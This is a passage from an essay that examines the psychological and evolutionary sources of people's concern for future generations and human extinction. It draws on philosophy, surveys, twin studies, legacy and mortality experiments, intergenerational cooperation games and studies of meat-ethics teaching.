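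Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book based on these lectures, objected that he seemed to be pointing out that people already care about the future, when the question was why they should. That may be a serious problem for a theory of ethics, but a causal explanation depends on what people already care about and why.

As a causal explanation, attachment fits well with learning from reward, because people become attached to music or to a town through years of frequent feedback. Whether claim 2 holds then depends on how specifically we describe what they value, as with the woman who doesn't want a future without dogs. Pope's idea that people flinch at a future without trees or cats is very similar.

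The reasons of interest could also support the deflationary view. A novelist may want humanity to survive so that somebody will read her. Her goal extends beyond her lifetime, but future people matter to her only as readers. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they already matter to us. Greaves found this reply obscure, because the reasons of interest then seem to add nothing to the other three.

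### How many people attachment can reach

Somebody who loves humanity wants future generations to exist and live well. Ten billion people living good lives on Earth for the next million years would give her most of what she wants. She might be pleased if they also settled other galaxies, but she need not consider a century's delay a disaster. So attachment supports Bostrom's wish to prevent extinction much better than it supports his claim that every second of delay is a terrible loss.

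Attachment may even count against some of the futures in Bostrom's calculation. Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we should regret the destruction of a valuable thing even when something better replaces it. A utilitarian will exchange something worth 5 units for something worth 10, but Cohen thought we have some reason to keep what we have. The minds in Bostrom's larger estimate are simulated on machines around the stars. A person who is attached to human life as she knows it might not see these minds as a continuation of it.

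Attachment also seems to weaken with distance in time. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because such a distant end seems no reason to neglect homework. But Scheffler thinks many of us would stop doing things at least as important as homework if an asteroid were going to destroy the Earth thirty days after our deaths.

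So attachment alone probably can't produce a concern for astronomically many possible people, but it could supply the desire that Hume thought people must have before an argument can motivate them. A man who already wants his grandchildren's world to survive may read Bostrom, see no good reason to stop at his grandchildren, and extend his concern because he dislikes being inconsistent. This fits Bostrom's radio talk, where sympathy and a sense of debt to earlier generations seem to have come before the calculation.

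### Careful reasoners who disagree

If reason were the main source of concern for the far future, people who reason carefully about it should reach roughly the same conclusions. Beard and Kaczmarek, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction, argue that we should care less about wellbeing the later it comes, because people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. They call the idea that future happiness is worth less in itself absurd.

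Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining accident. Injured miners are lying in two shafts, A and B, and a tunnel lets people go from A to B but not back. You are in A and can help only one miner. Only people in A can help the injured there, while people from both shafts can help those in B. If everyone in A cared equally about both groups, the injured in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should favour the miners in A, which stands for the present.

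This depends on the people in B being willing to help. In a footnote, Beard and Kaczmarek leave open what we should do if we became very confident that future people wouldn't help one another. The argument also has little force against extinction, since people who would have lived afterwards can't go back and prevent it.

They also use an argument from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up brings every later generation 0.001 units, forever. After a thousand generations the total return equals the investment, and it keeps growing after that. If we don't discount benefits to later generations, the first generation should give up nearly everything it has. Arrow thought this was an unacceptable burden and concluded that we should discount.

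Someone else could accept the same reasoning and conclude that we should make enormous sacrifices. Logic shows only that we can't reject both the sacrifices and the discounting. A person rejects whichever she finds harder to accept, and that depends on what she already cares about. So even people who care deeply about being consistent can reach opposite conclusions from the same argument.

Beard and Kaczmarek still agree with Bostrom that preventing extinction is important, though they make the disagreement look larger than it is by presenting his 2003 paper as a case for speed and leaving out its conclusion that safety comes first. They say that caring less about later wellbeing would reduce our duty to prevent extinction by a relatively small and unimportant amount. That is doubtful if the discount is a fixed percentage each year. With a discount of 1% a year and a steady level of wellbeing,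 the whole future is worth only 100 years of the present. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth one year of everybody's wellbeing. That is far less than Bostrom's 10 million years, but still large enough that most governments would do well to act on it.

A defender of reason can point out that experts also disagree about hard questions in mathematics and science, at least for a while. The disagreement here is also narrower than it first seems, because both sides think that when something happens doesn't matter in itself and that extinction would be terrible. Reasoning may have led them to agree on this much, but they may also have mostly agreed from the start, since people who study extinction for a living probably cared about it beforehand.

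Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of discounting, took both sides. In a 1928 paper, he called caring less about later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. But in an essay published after his death, he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny coins. He applied the same perspective to time. The world would one day cool and everything would die, but that was so far off that its present value was almost nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that he may have adopted the stricter principle only to give his economics a coherent moral framework. If so, even a reasoner as able as Ramsey could work out what follows from treating all times equally without coming to care about the end of the world.

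## Surveys and twin studies: how common the concern is and how far it is inherited

Few people have thought about discounting as hard as Ramsey did, so he is a poor guide to how most people feel about the end of the world. Psychologists have now asked several thousand more typical people how they feel about it.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. That is weak evidence of concern for the far future, because people may simply not want everyone alive today to die. So the researchers adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants which was the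 bigger change for the worse, going from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%.

The deaths of 80% of humanity are four times as many as the deaths of the remaining 20%. Someone who thinks losing the last 20% matters more must be counting something besides deaths, such as the people who would have lived later. Schubert and colleagues describe those who hold this view as finding extinction uniquely bad.

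The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some of them got one of four different versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, people became sterile instead of dying. The third reminded participants that humanity could recover from a near-extinction and have a long future. The fourth described the long future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

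| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, so concern for the far future is rare partly because people seldom think about it. But half or more of those who got the reminder still thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more.

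The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertility case, which he expected people to find deeply depressing. They may well do so, since this question only asked them to compare two changes. But most of them didn't think the loss of all later generations was the worst part. (In the US sample, the difference between the sterility version and the original was also small enough to be chance.)

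The utopia version is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. It described a long and wonderful future and also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Participants may have cared about the happy people who would never live, or about the loss of music and science. When the 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, their average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. This weakly supports premise 3 of the argument for longtermism, that more good lives are better than fewer.

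Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing it. They recruited those people through an effective altruism newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk, where Parfit's argument is well known, so some of them could have joined for other reasons and learned the judgement afterwards.

### Concern for people a million years away

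Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) asked 6,866 Americans directly about future people, across eight studies. In the final questionnaire, participants rate seven statements from 0 to 100, such as that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. They rate each statement separately for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Most people's ratings fell for more distant dates, but between 17% and 23% gave high ratings for every date. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) used an earlier scale of longtermist beliefs and put the figure at about 25% of the US population.

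Far fewer than a fifth of Americans do anything about the year 3000. The survey statements are easy to agree with, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off for a high rating, usually 75. In one study, 63% of participants called themselves longtermists after reading a short description of the idea.

In another of the studies, participants divided 100 points of moral concern among 12 kinds of being, including family, strangers, animals and future people. Those who had rated every date highly gave about 8 points to future people and 61 to family and others close to them. The rest gave about 4 and 70. So even the people who were impartial between the year 3000 and the year 1,000,000 favored their own families over future people. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a preprint covering 15 studies, reports that future generations consistently receive less moral concern than present-day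 outgroups.

Syropoulos and colleagues also tested whether people would work to benefit the future. Participants searched pages of two-digit numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second one. Each page earned 10 to 30 cents for a charity that tries to protect humanity's long-term future, and participants could stop after any page. People with high concern for every date completed an average of 3.3 pages, compared with 2.1 for everyone else. Differences in concern accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how many pages people completed. Still, they worked for future strangers with no friends watching, which is some evidence that such concern is more than talk.

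In The Conversation (2026), researchers describe two surveys of 1,000 US adults in all, which found that Americans care substantially about future generations but underestimate how much other Americans do. This is a problem for the view that concern comes from general approval, because someone who thinks her neighbours don't care should expect little praise for caring. However, people may exaggerate their own concern, and Byrnes's theory only requires approval from a few friends or idols.

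Preventing human extinction ranks low when people have to compare it with other causes. Of 185 Americans surveyed by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. They were asked about extinction within the next hundred years, which could kill them or their children, so they had selfish and family reasons to rank it higher. They didn't consider the risk negligible either, since their median estimate of its probability was 5%.

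Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Most answered the practice questions correctly, and the researchers told them to apply the method to extinction. These participants gave preventing extinction no higher priority than people who hadn't had the lesson did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning produces the concern, because the lesson taught a way of calculating and didn't argue that future lives count.

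### Numbers and feelings

Bostrom's argument depends on very large numbers, and people's feelings respond poorly to these. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group was told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

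Critics point out that even 200,000 was a small share of all the birds, so people may have been thinking in proportions. But somebody who thinks in proportions won't respond to Bostrom's numbers either, because extinction always means losing 100% of humanity's future, whether that is 10¹⁰ people or 10³⁸.

Coleman and colleagues found something similar when they asked how likely a disaster would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some participants answered first for a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and then for one that would kill everyone on Earth. Their median answer for the whole world was 9.5%. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so anyone whose concern grew in proportion to the deaths should have required a probability 8,000 times lower. That would be 0.0125% even if they had required certainty for the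 city. Participants who hadn't considered the city first gave a median of 20%, so the comparison made some difference, but it didn't lead people to give preventing extinction a higher priority relative to issues like healthcare.

We would expect this from the simple learning rule described earlier. For the girl who learned to value helping, the feature "someone is helped" either applies or doesn't, so she values helping a million people no more than helping one. She could learn to value larger numbers more if helping two people brought her two smiles, but she couldn't learn the value of helping 10³⁸ people this way, because nobody receives that many smiles.

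Suppose people's feelings kept growing by 10% for every hundredfold increase in numbers, as in the bird study. Going from the eight billion people alive today to Bostrom's 10³⁸ multiplies the number by 100 about fourteen times, and 1.1¹⁴ is about 3.8. All those future people would then move someone less than four times as much as everyone alive today does. The exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously, but it suggests that feelings alone can't make concern grow in proportion to the number of people.

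So a person whose motive depends on the size of the future must get it partly by calculating that size and then caring about the answer. Such people probably exist, but there can't be many. Others who work to prevent extinction may be moved by something that doesn't need large numbers, such as horror at the idea of there being no more people. They might quote Bostrom's figures sincerely and feel just as strongly if those figures were off by twenty orders of magnitude.

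### Care for descendants

Perhaps selection built this horror into us. On the inherited account, people care about their descendants, their lineage and what they leave behind because ancestors who did so left more surviving descendants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection tends to favour a costly act of help when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper's reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* is how closely they are related. For a child, *r* is 1/2, and it halves with each generation. If generations last 25 years, a descendant born in 100 years has an *r* of 1/16, and one born in 500 years has an *r* of about one in a million. If concern follows relatedness, it should therefore almost vanish within a few centuries.

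People's ratings fall much more slowly than that. In an early study by Syropoulos and colleagues, one group rated the same seven statements first for 100 years from now and then for later dates. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average was 6.10 for 100 years, 5.94 for 500 years and 5.52 for 10,000 years. A different group rated 10,000 years first and gave it 6.05, almost the same as the first group's rating for 100 years. Cultures also teach people to look further ahead than relatedness would suggest. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's principle that people should consider the seventh generation, for which *r* is only 1/128.

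A defender of the inherited account can reply that concern for a lineage as a whole needn't fade, because people have more descendants in each later generation. If everyone has two children, a woman has two children with an *r* of 1/2, four grandchildren with an *r* of 1/4, and so on. The total is 1 in every generation, at least until her descendants start marrying each other.

But selection should still favour one's own lineage over other people's, and preventing extinction helps all lineages equally. A gene that made people give up resources to save everybody would leave its carriers slightly worse off than their neighbours, so it would become rarer. It could spread if groups with many carriers outlasted other groups, but biologists disagree about how often that happens, and humanity as a whole has had no rival to outlast. Our ancestors also had very few ways to affect people 500 years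 later, so there was almost no such behaviour for selection to favour. It could much more easily favour care for children and grandchildren, whom people could see and feed.

The task with 100 points gives some support to the inherited account, because people gave most of their points to those close to them. But people with high concern for every date gave fewer points to those close to them, which we might not expect if concern for the future were an extension of family feeling. Appeals on behalf of future generations likewise moved points from members of people's own group to future people (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025). The total was fixed, so the points for future people had to be taken from somebody, but they could have come from strangers or animals. A better test would ask people to choose between their own descendants and somebody else's, all living in the same distant century.

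### What twins can tell us

Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genetic variants in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary. If families treat both kinds of twins equally alike, a simple estimate is

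heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

In 1986, the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues published a study of 573 pairs of British twins who had answered questions about how often they did things like give to charity or help strangers. The correlation was 0.53 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, and doubling the difference gives a heritability of 56%. Using a more careful method, the researchers estimated heritability at about half and found almost no effect of growing up in the same home. Rushton is notorious for his discredited work on race, so other evidence is useful. In 2009, David Cesarini and colleagues reported on Swedish twins who divided real money between themselves and a charity. Genetic differences explained only about 20% of the variation in giving. Chance may affect people's actual gifts more than it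 affects how they describe themselves.

Twin studies of values find similar amounts of genetic influence. In 2005, John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported that genes explained about 43% of the differences in American twins' political attitudes, and a shared upbringing about 22%. The same year, Laura Koenig and colleagues published a study in which adult male twins described how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in childhood and 44% in adulthood, while the effect of the shared home fell from 56% to 18%. Byrnes's account predicts this pattern for concern for the far future, but these studies measured religion, politics and everyday kindness. Researchers would have to ask twins about the far future to find out whether concern for it is heritable too.

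Even if concern for future people is heritable, people need not inherit a concern for the distant future itself. Suppose two sisters learn to value helping by the rule described earlier, and their genes make a smile worth 1 to the first and 0.4 to the second. After enough experience, the first expects a reward of 1 from helping anyone, including someone born 300 years from now, and the second expects 0.4. A twin study of people like them would find that concern for future people was highly heritable. Yet each sister would have learned that concern from frequent reward, as claim 1 says, and her genes would have affected only how rewarding she found a smile.

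Genes could also act through temperament. An anxious person may dread extinction more than a calm one, and a curious person is more likely to read philosophy and meet people who admire concern for the future.

A trait's heritability doesn't show whether it is innate or learned. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because genes determine sex. The number of fingers is barely heritable, because genes give nearly everyone ten and most of the differences come from accidents. If selection had given everybody the same concern for descendants, the heritability of that concern would be zero.

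A small effect of the shared home doesn't rule out an effect of culture either, because twins raised in different Swedish homes still share Swedish culture. If a whole country learned to care about future generations, the average level of concern would rise, but a study of differences within that country might not detect the change.

### Miller's criticism of shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence of this kind against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He interpreted the theory as the view that people inherit a few crude rewards, much the same in everyone, and learn all their other values from experience. He argued that if genes set up the reward system before birth and the environment shaped values from then on, heritability should fall as people grow up, but it rises for many psychological traits.

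Pope replied that he was surprised Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate view. He hadn't studied behaviour genetics much, but guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. He saw no reason to think that everyone has the same rewards. He thought breeders could not have produced tame foxes by selection if foxes' rewards didn't vary. He also pointed out that the reward system keeps working throughout life. An artificial learner acts at random before training, whatever its programmers have chosen to reward, and its behaviour depends more and more on those rewards as it learns.

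Byrnes made the same point with an imaginary woman called Alice, whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarianism. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for it, so she doesn't become authoritarian as a child. As an adult she comes across such arguments, and they appeal to her. Her genes influence her politics more at forty than at ten because she needed time to find ideas that suited her. By the same reasoning, someone could be born receptive to longtermism but not discover this until she read Bostrom's work.

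These replies are a good answer to the argument about age, but they also show how little we can learn about shard theory from heritability. Pope doesn't think the theory predicts any particular level of heritability, although he says it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one critic agreed with Miller that human values are largely genetic but complained that heritability couldn't support his conclusions. Miller asked what measure would be better, and the critic didn't have one ready.

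The more useful disagreement is about what genes can specify. Pope and Turner had argued that the genome can't directly make people fear death, because each person learns the concept of death and stores it in a different set of neurons, so there is no fixed place in the brain where a gene could attach the fear. Miller objected that the genome doesn't have to locate a finished design to build it, since it builds spines and retinas without scanning them. He added that genes can also rely on regular features of the world to complete a design. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, for example, but he thought it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air.

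Miller is right that an innate concern could need experience to develop. If every child grows up among parents and babies, genes that depend on that experience can still produce adults who love their children. But our ancestors never met anybody from a thousand years in the future, so they had no regular experience through which genes could have built a concern for such people. Miller's argument works well for love of one's children, but Pope's seems stronger for concern about people in the year 3000.

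Miller also suspects that our most important rewards resist outside influence, because other people would exploit any easy way to change what we want. This is a reasonable objection to the theory that a group can teach its members to care about almost anything. If Anna's friends could make her spend her life helping strangers in the distant future, less scrupulous friends could make her spend it serving them instead. But people do give their lives to armies and cults, so any such resistance is far from complete.

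### Wanting to be remembered

Syropoulos and colleagues found that people who care about distant generations also tend to care about their own legacy, feel connected to their future selves and think resources should go where they help the most people, however distant. They are no more willing than others to harm one person for the greater good, though utilitarians commonly accept such harm. So they look more like generous people who think ahead than like strict utilitarians.

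The link with legacy matters most for the deflationary view. Participants said whether they wanted to receive a longtermist newsletter, have a chance to win a book on the subject, or pledge 10% of their income to charities for the future. In a study of 542 people, legacy concern predicted these answers more than twice as strongly as concern for future generations (coefficients of 0.20 and 0.08 on a common scale), though the smaller coefficient could have been due to chance. In a larger study of 1,535 people, the coefficients were 0.24 and 0.10, and both were too large to be due to chance.

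The legacy questions cover both the wish to be remembered and the wish to leave something lasting, so the correlation doesn't show that these people mainly want posterity to remember them. It could arise because people who love future generations naturally want to leave them something, because wanting a legacy leads people to love future generations, or because an inherited generous temperament produces both. Surveying more people wouldn't separate these explanations. To find out whether a wish for a legacy leads people to help future generations, researchers have to strengthen that wish in some people and see whether they give up more than the rest.

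## Experiments on sacrifice for future people

Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, strengthened people's wish to leave a legacy by having them write about it. They recruited 312 Americans online and randomly chose some to write an essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay took about six and a half minutes. Both this group and the rest, who wrote nothing, then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average, and the others gave $2.31.

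The essay raised donations, but it may not have done so by making people want to be remembered. The instructions also asked people to think about the good they would do for later generations, such as the skills they would teach. People who have just described the good they will do for the future may find it awkward to keep all the money, because of the desire for consistency that Singer describes. The control group wrote nothing, so we also can't tell whether a thoughtful essay on another subject would have worked as well. The essay raised people's reported wish for a legacy only from 4.19 to 4.47 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the evidence that this rise explained the extra donations was weak enough to be due to chance.

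The sacrifice was also tiny. Only one of the 245 people in a pilot study won the bonus, so promising a dollar of it cost each person less than half a cent on average. If the main experiment ran its lottery the same way, the essay led people to give up about a third of a cent more.

### Reminders of death

Fear of death is one of the more immediate motives that might explain Bostrom's interest in the future. In *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, Wade-Benzoni (2006) proposed that it might also explain other people's generosity towards future generations. She drew on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the thought of dying by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them. A gift to future generations does this better than a gift to somebody who needs a meal today, so she predicted that people who had just thought about death would favour future people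 over people in need now.

She and her colleagues tested this in *It's only a matter of time* (2012). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, participants in the first experiment were entered in a lottery and could promise part of any prize to charity. People usually give less when the benefits come later, but participants who had thought about death gave more.

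MarketSmart, a fundraising company, reports the average pledges from an experiment of this kind. People who wrote about dental pain pledged $258 to a charity when its work was described as meeting immediate needs, and $100 when it was described as making lasting improvements for people in the future. People who wrote about death pledged $81 for immediate needs and $236 for lasting improvements. If the groups were of equal size, those who wrote about death pledged about $159 on average and the others about $179, so thinking about death didn't make people more generous overall. It more than doubled pledges to help future people but cut pledges for immediate needs by more than two thirds.

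A general increase in kindness wouldn't have that effect. Wade-Benzoni's explanation is that a legacy offers "symbolic immortality" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2012). According to Herbert's *Legacy in Mind*, a second experiment found that the generosity came from a hope of connecting with future people and living on through them. Much of the motive is therefore close to self-regard, although someone who wants to feel connected to future people may also come to care about them.

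Other effects of death reminders have proved hard to reproduce. In a 1994 experiment, thinking about death strengthened American students' preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories for the Many Labs 4 project and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. They didn't test gifts to future people, so Wade-Benzoni's finding may still be right, but it needs its own large replication.

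Even if this result holds up, it supports the deflationary view less than it seems to. Someone who wants people to admire her in 2200 has a selfish goal that lies beyond her lifetime, like the novelist who wants readers after her death. A defender of claim 2 has to say that she really values the pleasure she gets now from imagining that admiration.

In the six experiments in *Leaving a legacy*, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky found that people felt more guilt and responsibility towards later generations when dividing burdens with them than when dividing benefits. They argue that these feelings make people more generous. If so, it should be easier to make people care about leaving nuclear waste to their successors than about failing to settle a galaxy for them. Most of what Bostrom calls astronomical waste is a benefit that nobody receives, and this research suggests that guilt alone won't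 make many people work to prevent it.

### A shared pool

Unlike the previous experiments, the game that Hauser, Rand and colleagues built in *Cooperating with the future* makes people choose between their own money and a particular successor's. In this intergenerational goods game, five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each can take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another follows.

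The researchers recruited Americans online and paid them up to a dollar for playing, so 10 units were worth about 50 cents. A player's earnings depend on what she takes and on whether earlier groups left her anything. The other four people in her group can't raise or lower her earnings, and later groups can't reward or punish her. If she cares only about money for herself, she should take 20. If she takes 10, she gives up about 50 cents, and only strangers who come after her can benefit.

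Of the people who made this choice, 68% took 10 or less. But of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool. Two still had a full pool by the third group, and none did by the fourth.

A pool can run out even when most people are considerate, because one person who takes 20 can push the total over 50 unless somebody else takes less than their share. If each player has a 68% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. The groups did slightly better, succeeding four times out of 18 (22%).

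In another 20 games, players voted on the amount each would receive, and every pool lasted until its game ended. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, which is the middle of the five proposals, so three considerate players could overrule two greedy ones. If 68% of people had still proposed 10 or less, at least three of the five would have done so about 81% of the time. The share actually rose to 88%, which raises that chance to almost 99%.

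Hauser and colleagues think more people held back because many will sacrifice only if others do. To test whether voting works only when it binds everyone, they ran a version in which three players were bound by a vote among themselves and two took whatever they liked. Most of these pools failed. In long games simulated from players' real decisions, only 1.5% of these pools survived 15 groups, compared with 84% when everyone was bound.

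But voting for restraint also costs a player much less than holding back when everyone chooses individually. If 88% of the others vote to hold back, her vote decides the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens about 7% of the time. Voting for restraint then costs her about three cents on average, and she loses money only when her vote saves the pool. When players choose individually, restraint costs her 50 cents every time. With 68% of the others holding back, all four do so only about one time in five, so her sacrifice is usually wasted.

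The 68% who gave up real money are therefore better evidence of concern for successors than the 88% who voted to. The researchers, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

The effect of voting is among the most reliable findings in this area. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 13 of them. They repeated the voting experiment with 22 new groups of five and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.82 in the original. They tested only the first group in each chain, so they didn't check how people behave when somebody else has left them a full pool. Some of the experiments that failed to replicate used brief prompts,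 such as showing people a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* to weaken their belief in God, which is a reason to trust the voting result more than the effect of a short essay on death.

### What the players cared about

The game supports the idea that people generalise from helping those they know to helping those they don't. The girl who learned to value helping found that it didn't matter whether the person she helped was present. Similarly, most players gave up 50 cents for people they would never see, though they had no obvious reward for doing so and nobody had given them a philosophical argument for it.

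However, the players could have had other reasons. An equal share of the 50 units is 10, and people learn early in life to take an equal share, whether or not they are thinking about who comes next. The researchers could also see what each player took. Under Byrnes's theory, players could imagine being admired even if they were completely anonymous.

If concern for successors were the only motive, the number of successors should matter a lot. Hauser and colleagues varied this number by changing the chance that another group would follow. At 80%, a group that leaves a full pool can expect four more groups, or 20 people, to follow if they all hold back too. At 60%, it can expect only one and a half groups, or seven or eight people. Lowering the chance from 80% to 60% made a voting group only an estimated 9 percentage points less likely to save the pool. When the researchers lowered the limit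 from 50 units to 30, each player had to give up 14 units instead of 10, and the estimated chance of saving the pool fell by about 29 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the lower limit also left less for each later player. Still, people seem to have responded much more to how much they had to give up than to how many others would benefit, much like the people who offered almost the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

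Players also act partly from self-interest when the rules allow it. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of being in the next generation themselves, and those players cooperated more. That chance is a small version of the hope in Bostrom's papers that people now alive will live to enjoy the future they protect. The effect disappeared when players heard a recording of people chatting. To explain this result, Chang and colleagues hypothesize that the noise made the population seem larger, so players felt less likely to benefit.

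### Having an impact or being remembered

The wish for a legacy can mean wanting to do lasting good or wanting people to remember you for it. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*. They had 230 people in China play a version of the intergenerational game in which each player starts with 10 tokens and can give some to a shared forest. If a group of three gives at least 15 tokens, the next generation can play, and otherwise the game ends.

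Before playing, one group wrote about having an impact on future generations and another wrote about their reputation with them. The impact group gave 6.48 tokens on average, the reputation group 6.01 and the control group 5.67. Only the impact group's increase over the control group was statistically significant.

Zha and colleagues conclude that only the wish for impact moved people to give more. That would count against the deflationary view, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. To show that one prompt works better than another, you have to compare them directly. Based on the averages and spreads in the paper, we would see a gap as large as the one between 6.48 and 6.01 about one time in twelve even if both prompts worked equally well. The reputation prompt may have had a smaller effect that a study of this size couldn't detect.

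The researchers suggest that the reputation prompt failed because people played anonymously and had no reputation to protect. This fits a simple theory that people want others to see what they do. It fits Byrnes's theory less well, because writing about how future people will remember you should be an excellent way to make you imagine an audience.

The other two players in each group were virtual, so it isn't clear that any real person stood to lose if the forest failed. Even the control group gave more than the 5 tokens per player that a group needed. People who give more than necessary may worry that the others will give too little, or may just like the idea of giving to a forest.

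In a separate experiment, Zha and colleagues had 180 people read about nature, and half of them read a version that kept calling it "our" nature. Those readers gave 6.74 tokens on average, compared with 6.30 for the rest. We would expect this from Scheffler's account, because people want things to last when they are attached to them. But the control groups in the two experiments differed by more than that (6.30 and 5.67), so ordinary differences between samples or tasks could matter as much as the wording did.

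A wish to have an impact can also be more self-regarding than it looks. Suppose a woman plans to pay for a forest that will shelter people in 200 years, then learns that somebody else has already paid for it. If she cares about those people, she should be relieved and spend the money on something else they need, but she will be disappointed if she wanted the forest to be *her* doing. None of the legacy experiments told participants that someone else had already provided the benefit, although this would be cheap to do and we would learn more from it than from having participants write another essay about being remembered.

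### Arguments that change what people buy

Studies of arguments against eating meat are useful here, even though they aren't about the future. Like future people, animals can't thank the people who help them, and a student who stops eating chicken never meets the chickens that benefit.

Singer claimed in *The Expanding Circle* that reasoning can lead people to form new desires. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested a related claim. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, took part in a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases over $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat,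 and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

That is about one meat purchase in seven, from a single discussion and a short reading. The receipts matter because they show what students bought without relying on their own reports. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, which covers an earlier version of the study, adds that meat eating hadn't gone back up during the two months of data.

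The video might have caused most of the effect, since a film about farm animals can upset people without giving them an argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), by the same researchers, tested this. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, but only half also saw a video with footage from factory farms. The two halves were about equally likely to say afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. Across both halves, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed the same for a comparison group that had no lesson. The drop may have been larger for students who saw the video, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students, so they couldn't be sure.

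This is the best experimental support for reason as a cause. But the students also spent 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and other students, and may have noticed which opinions those people respected. Rachels's argument also describes how farms treat animals, so readers can feel pity. Approval or pity could explain the results, but it's also possible that the argument changed students' minds, and pity and approval helped them act on it.

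In 2020 Andrew Jalil and colleagues reported that students bought less meat after a talk about its effects on the climate and on health, and in a later paper they found that the change had lasted three years. If people learn their values from frequent reward, they should stop making a sacrifice that brings them no reward. These students kept buying less meat, but they may still have enjoyed their meals, and they may also have believed that eating less meat was good for them.

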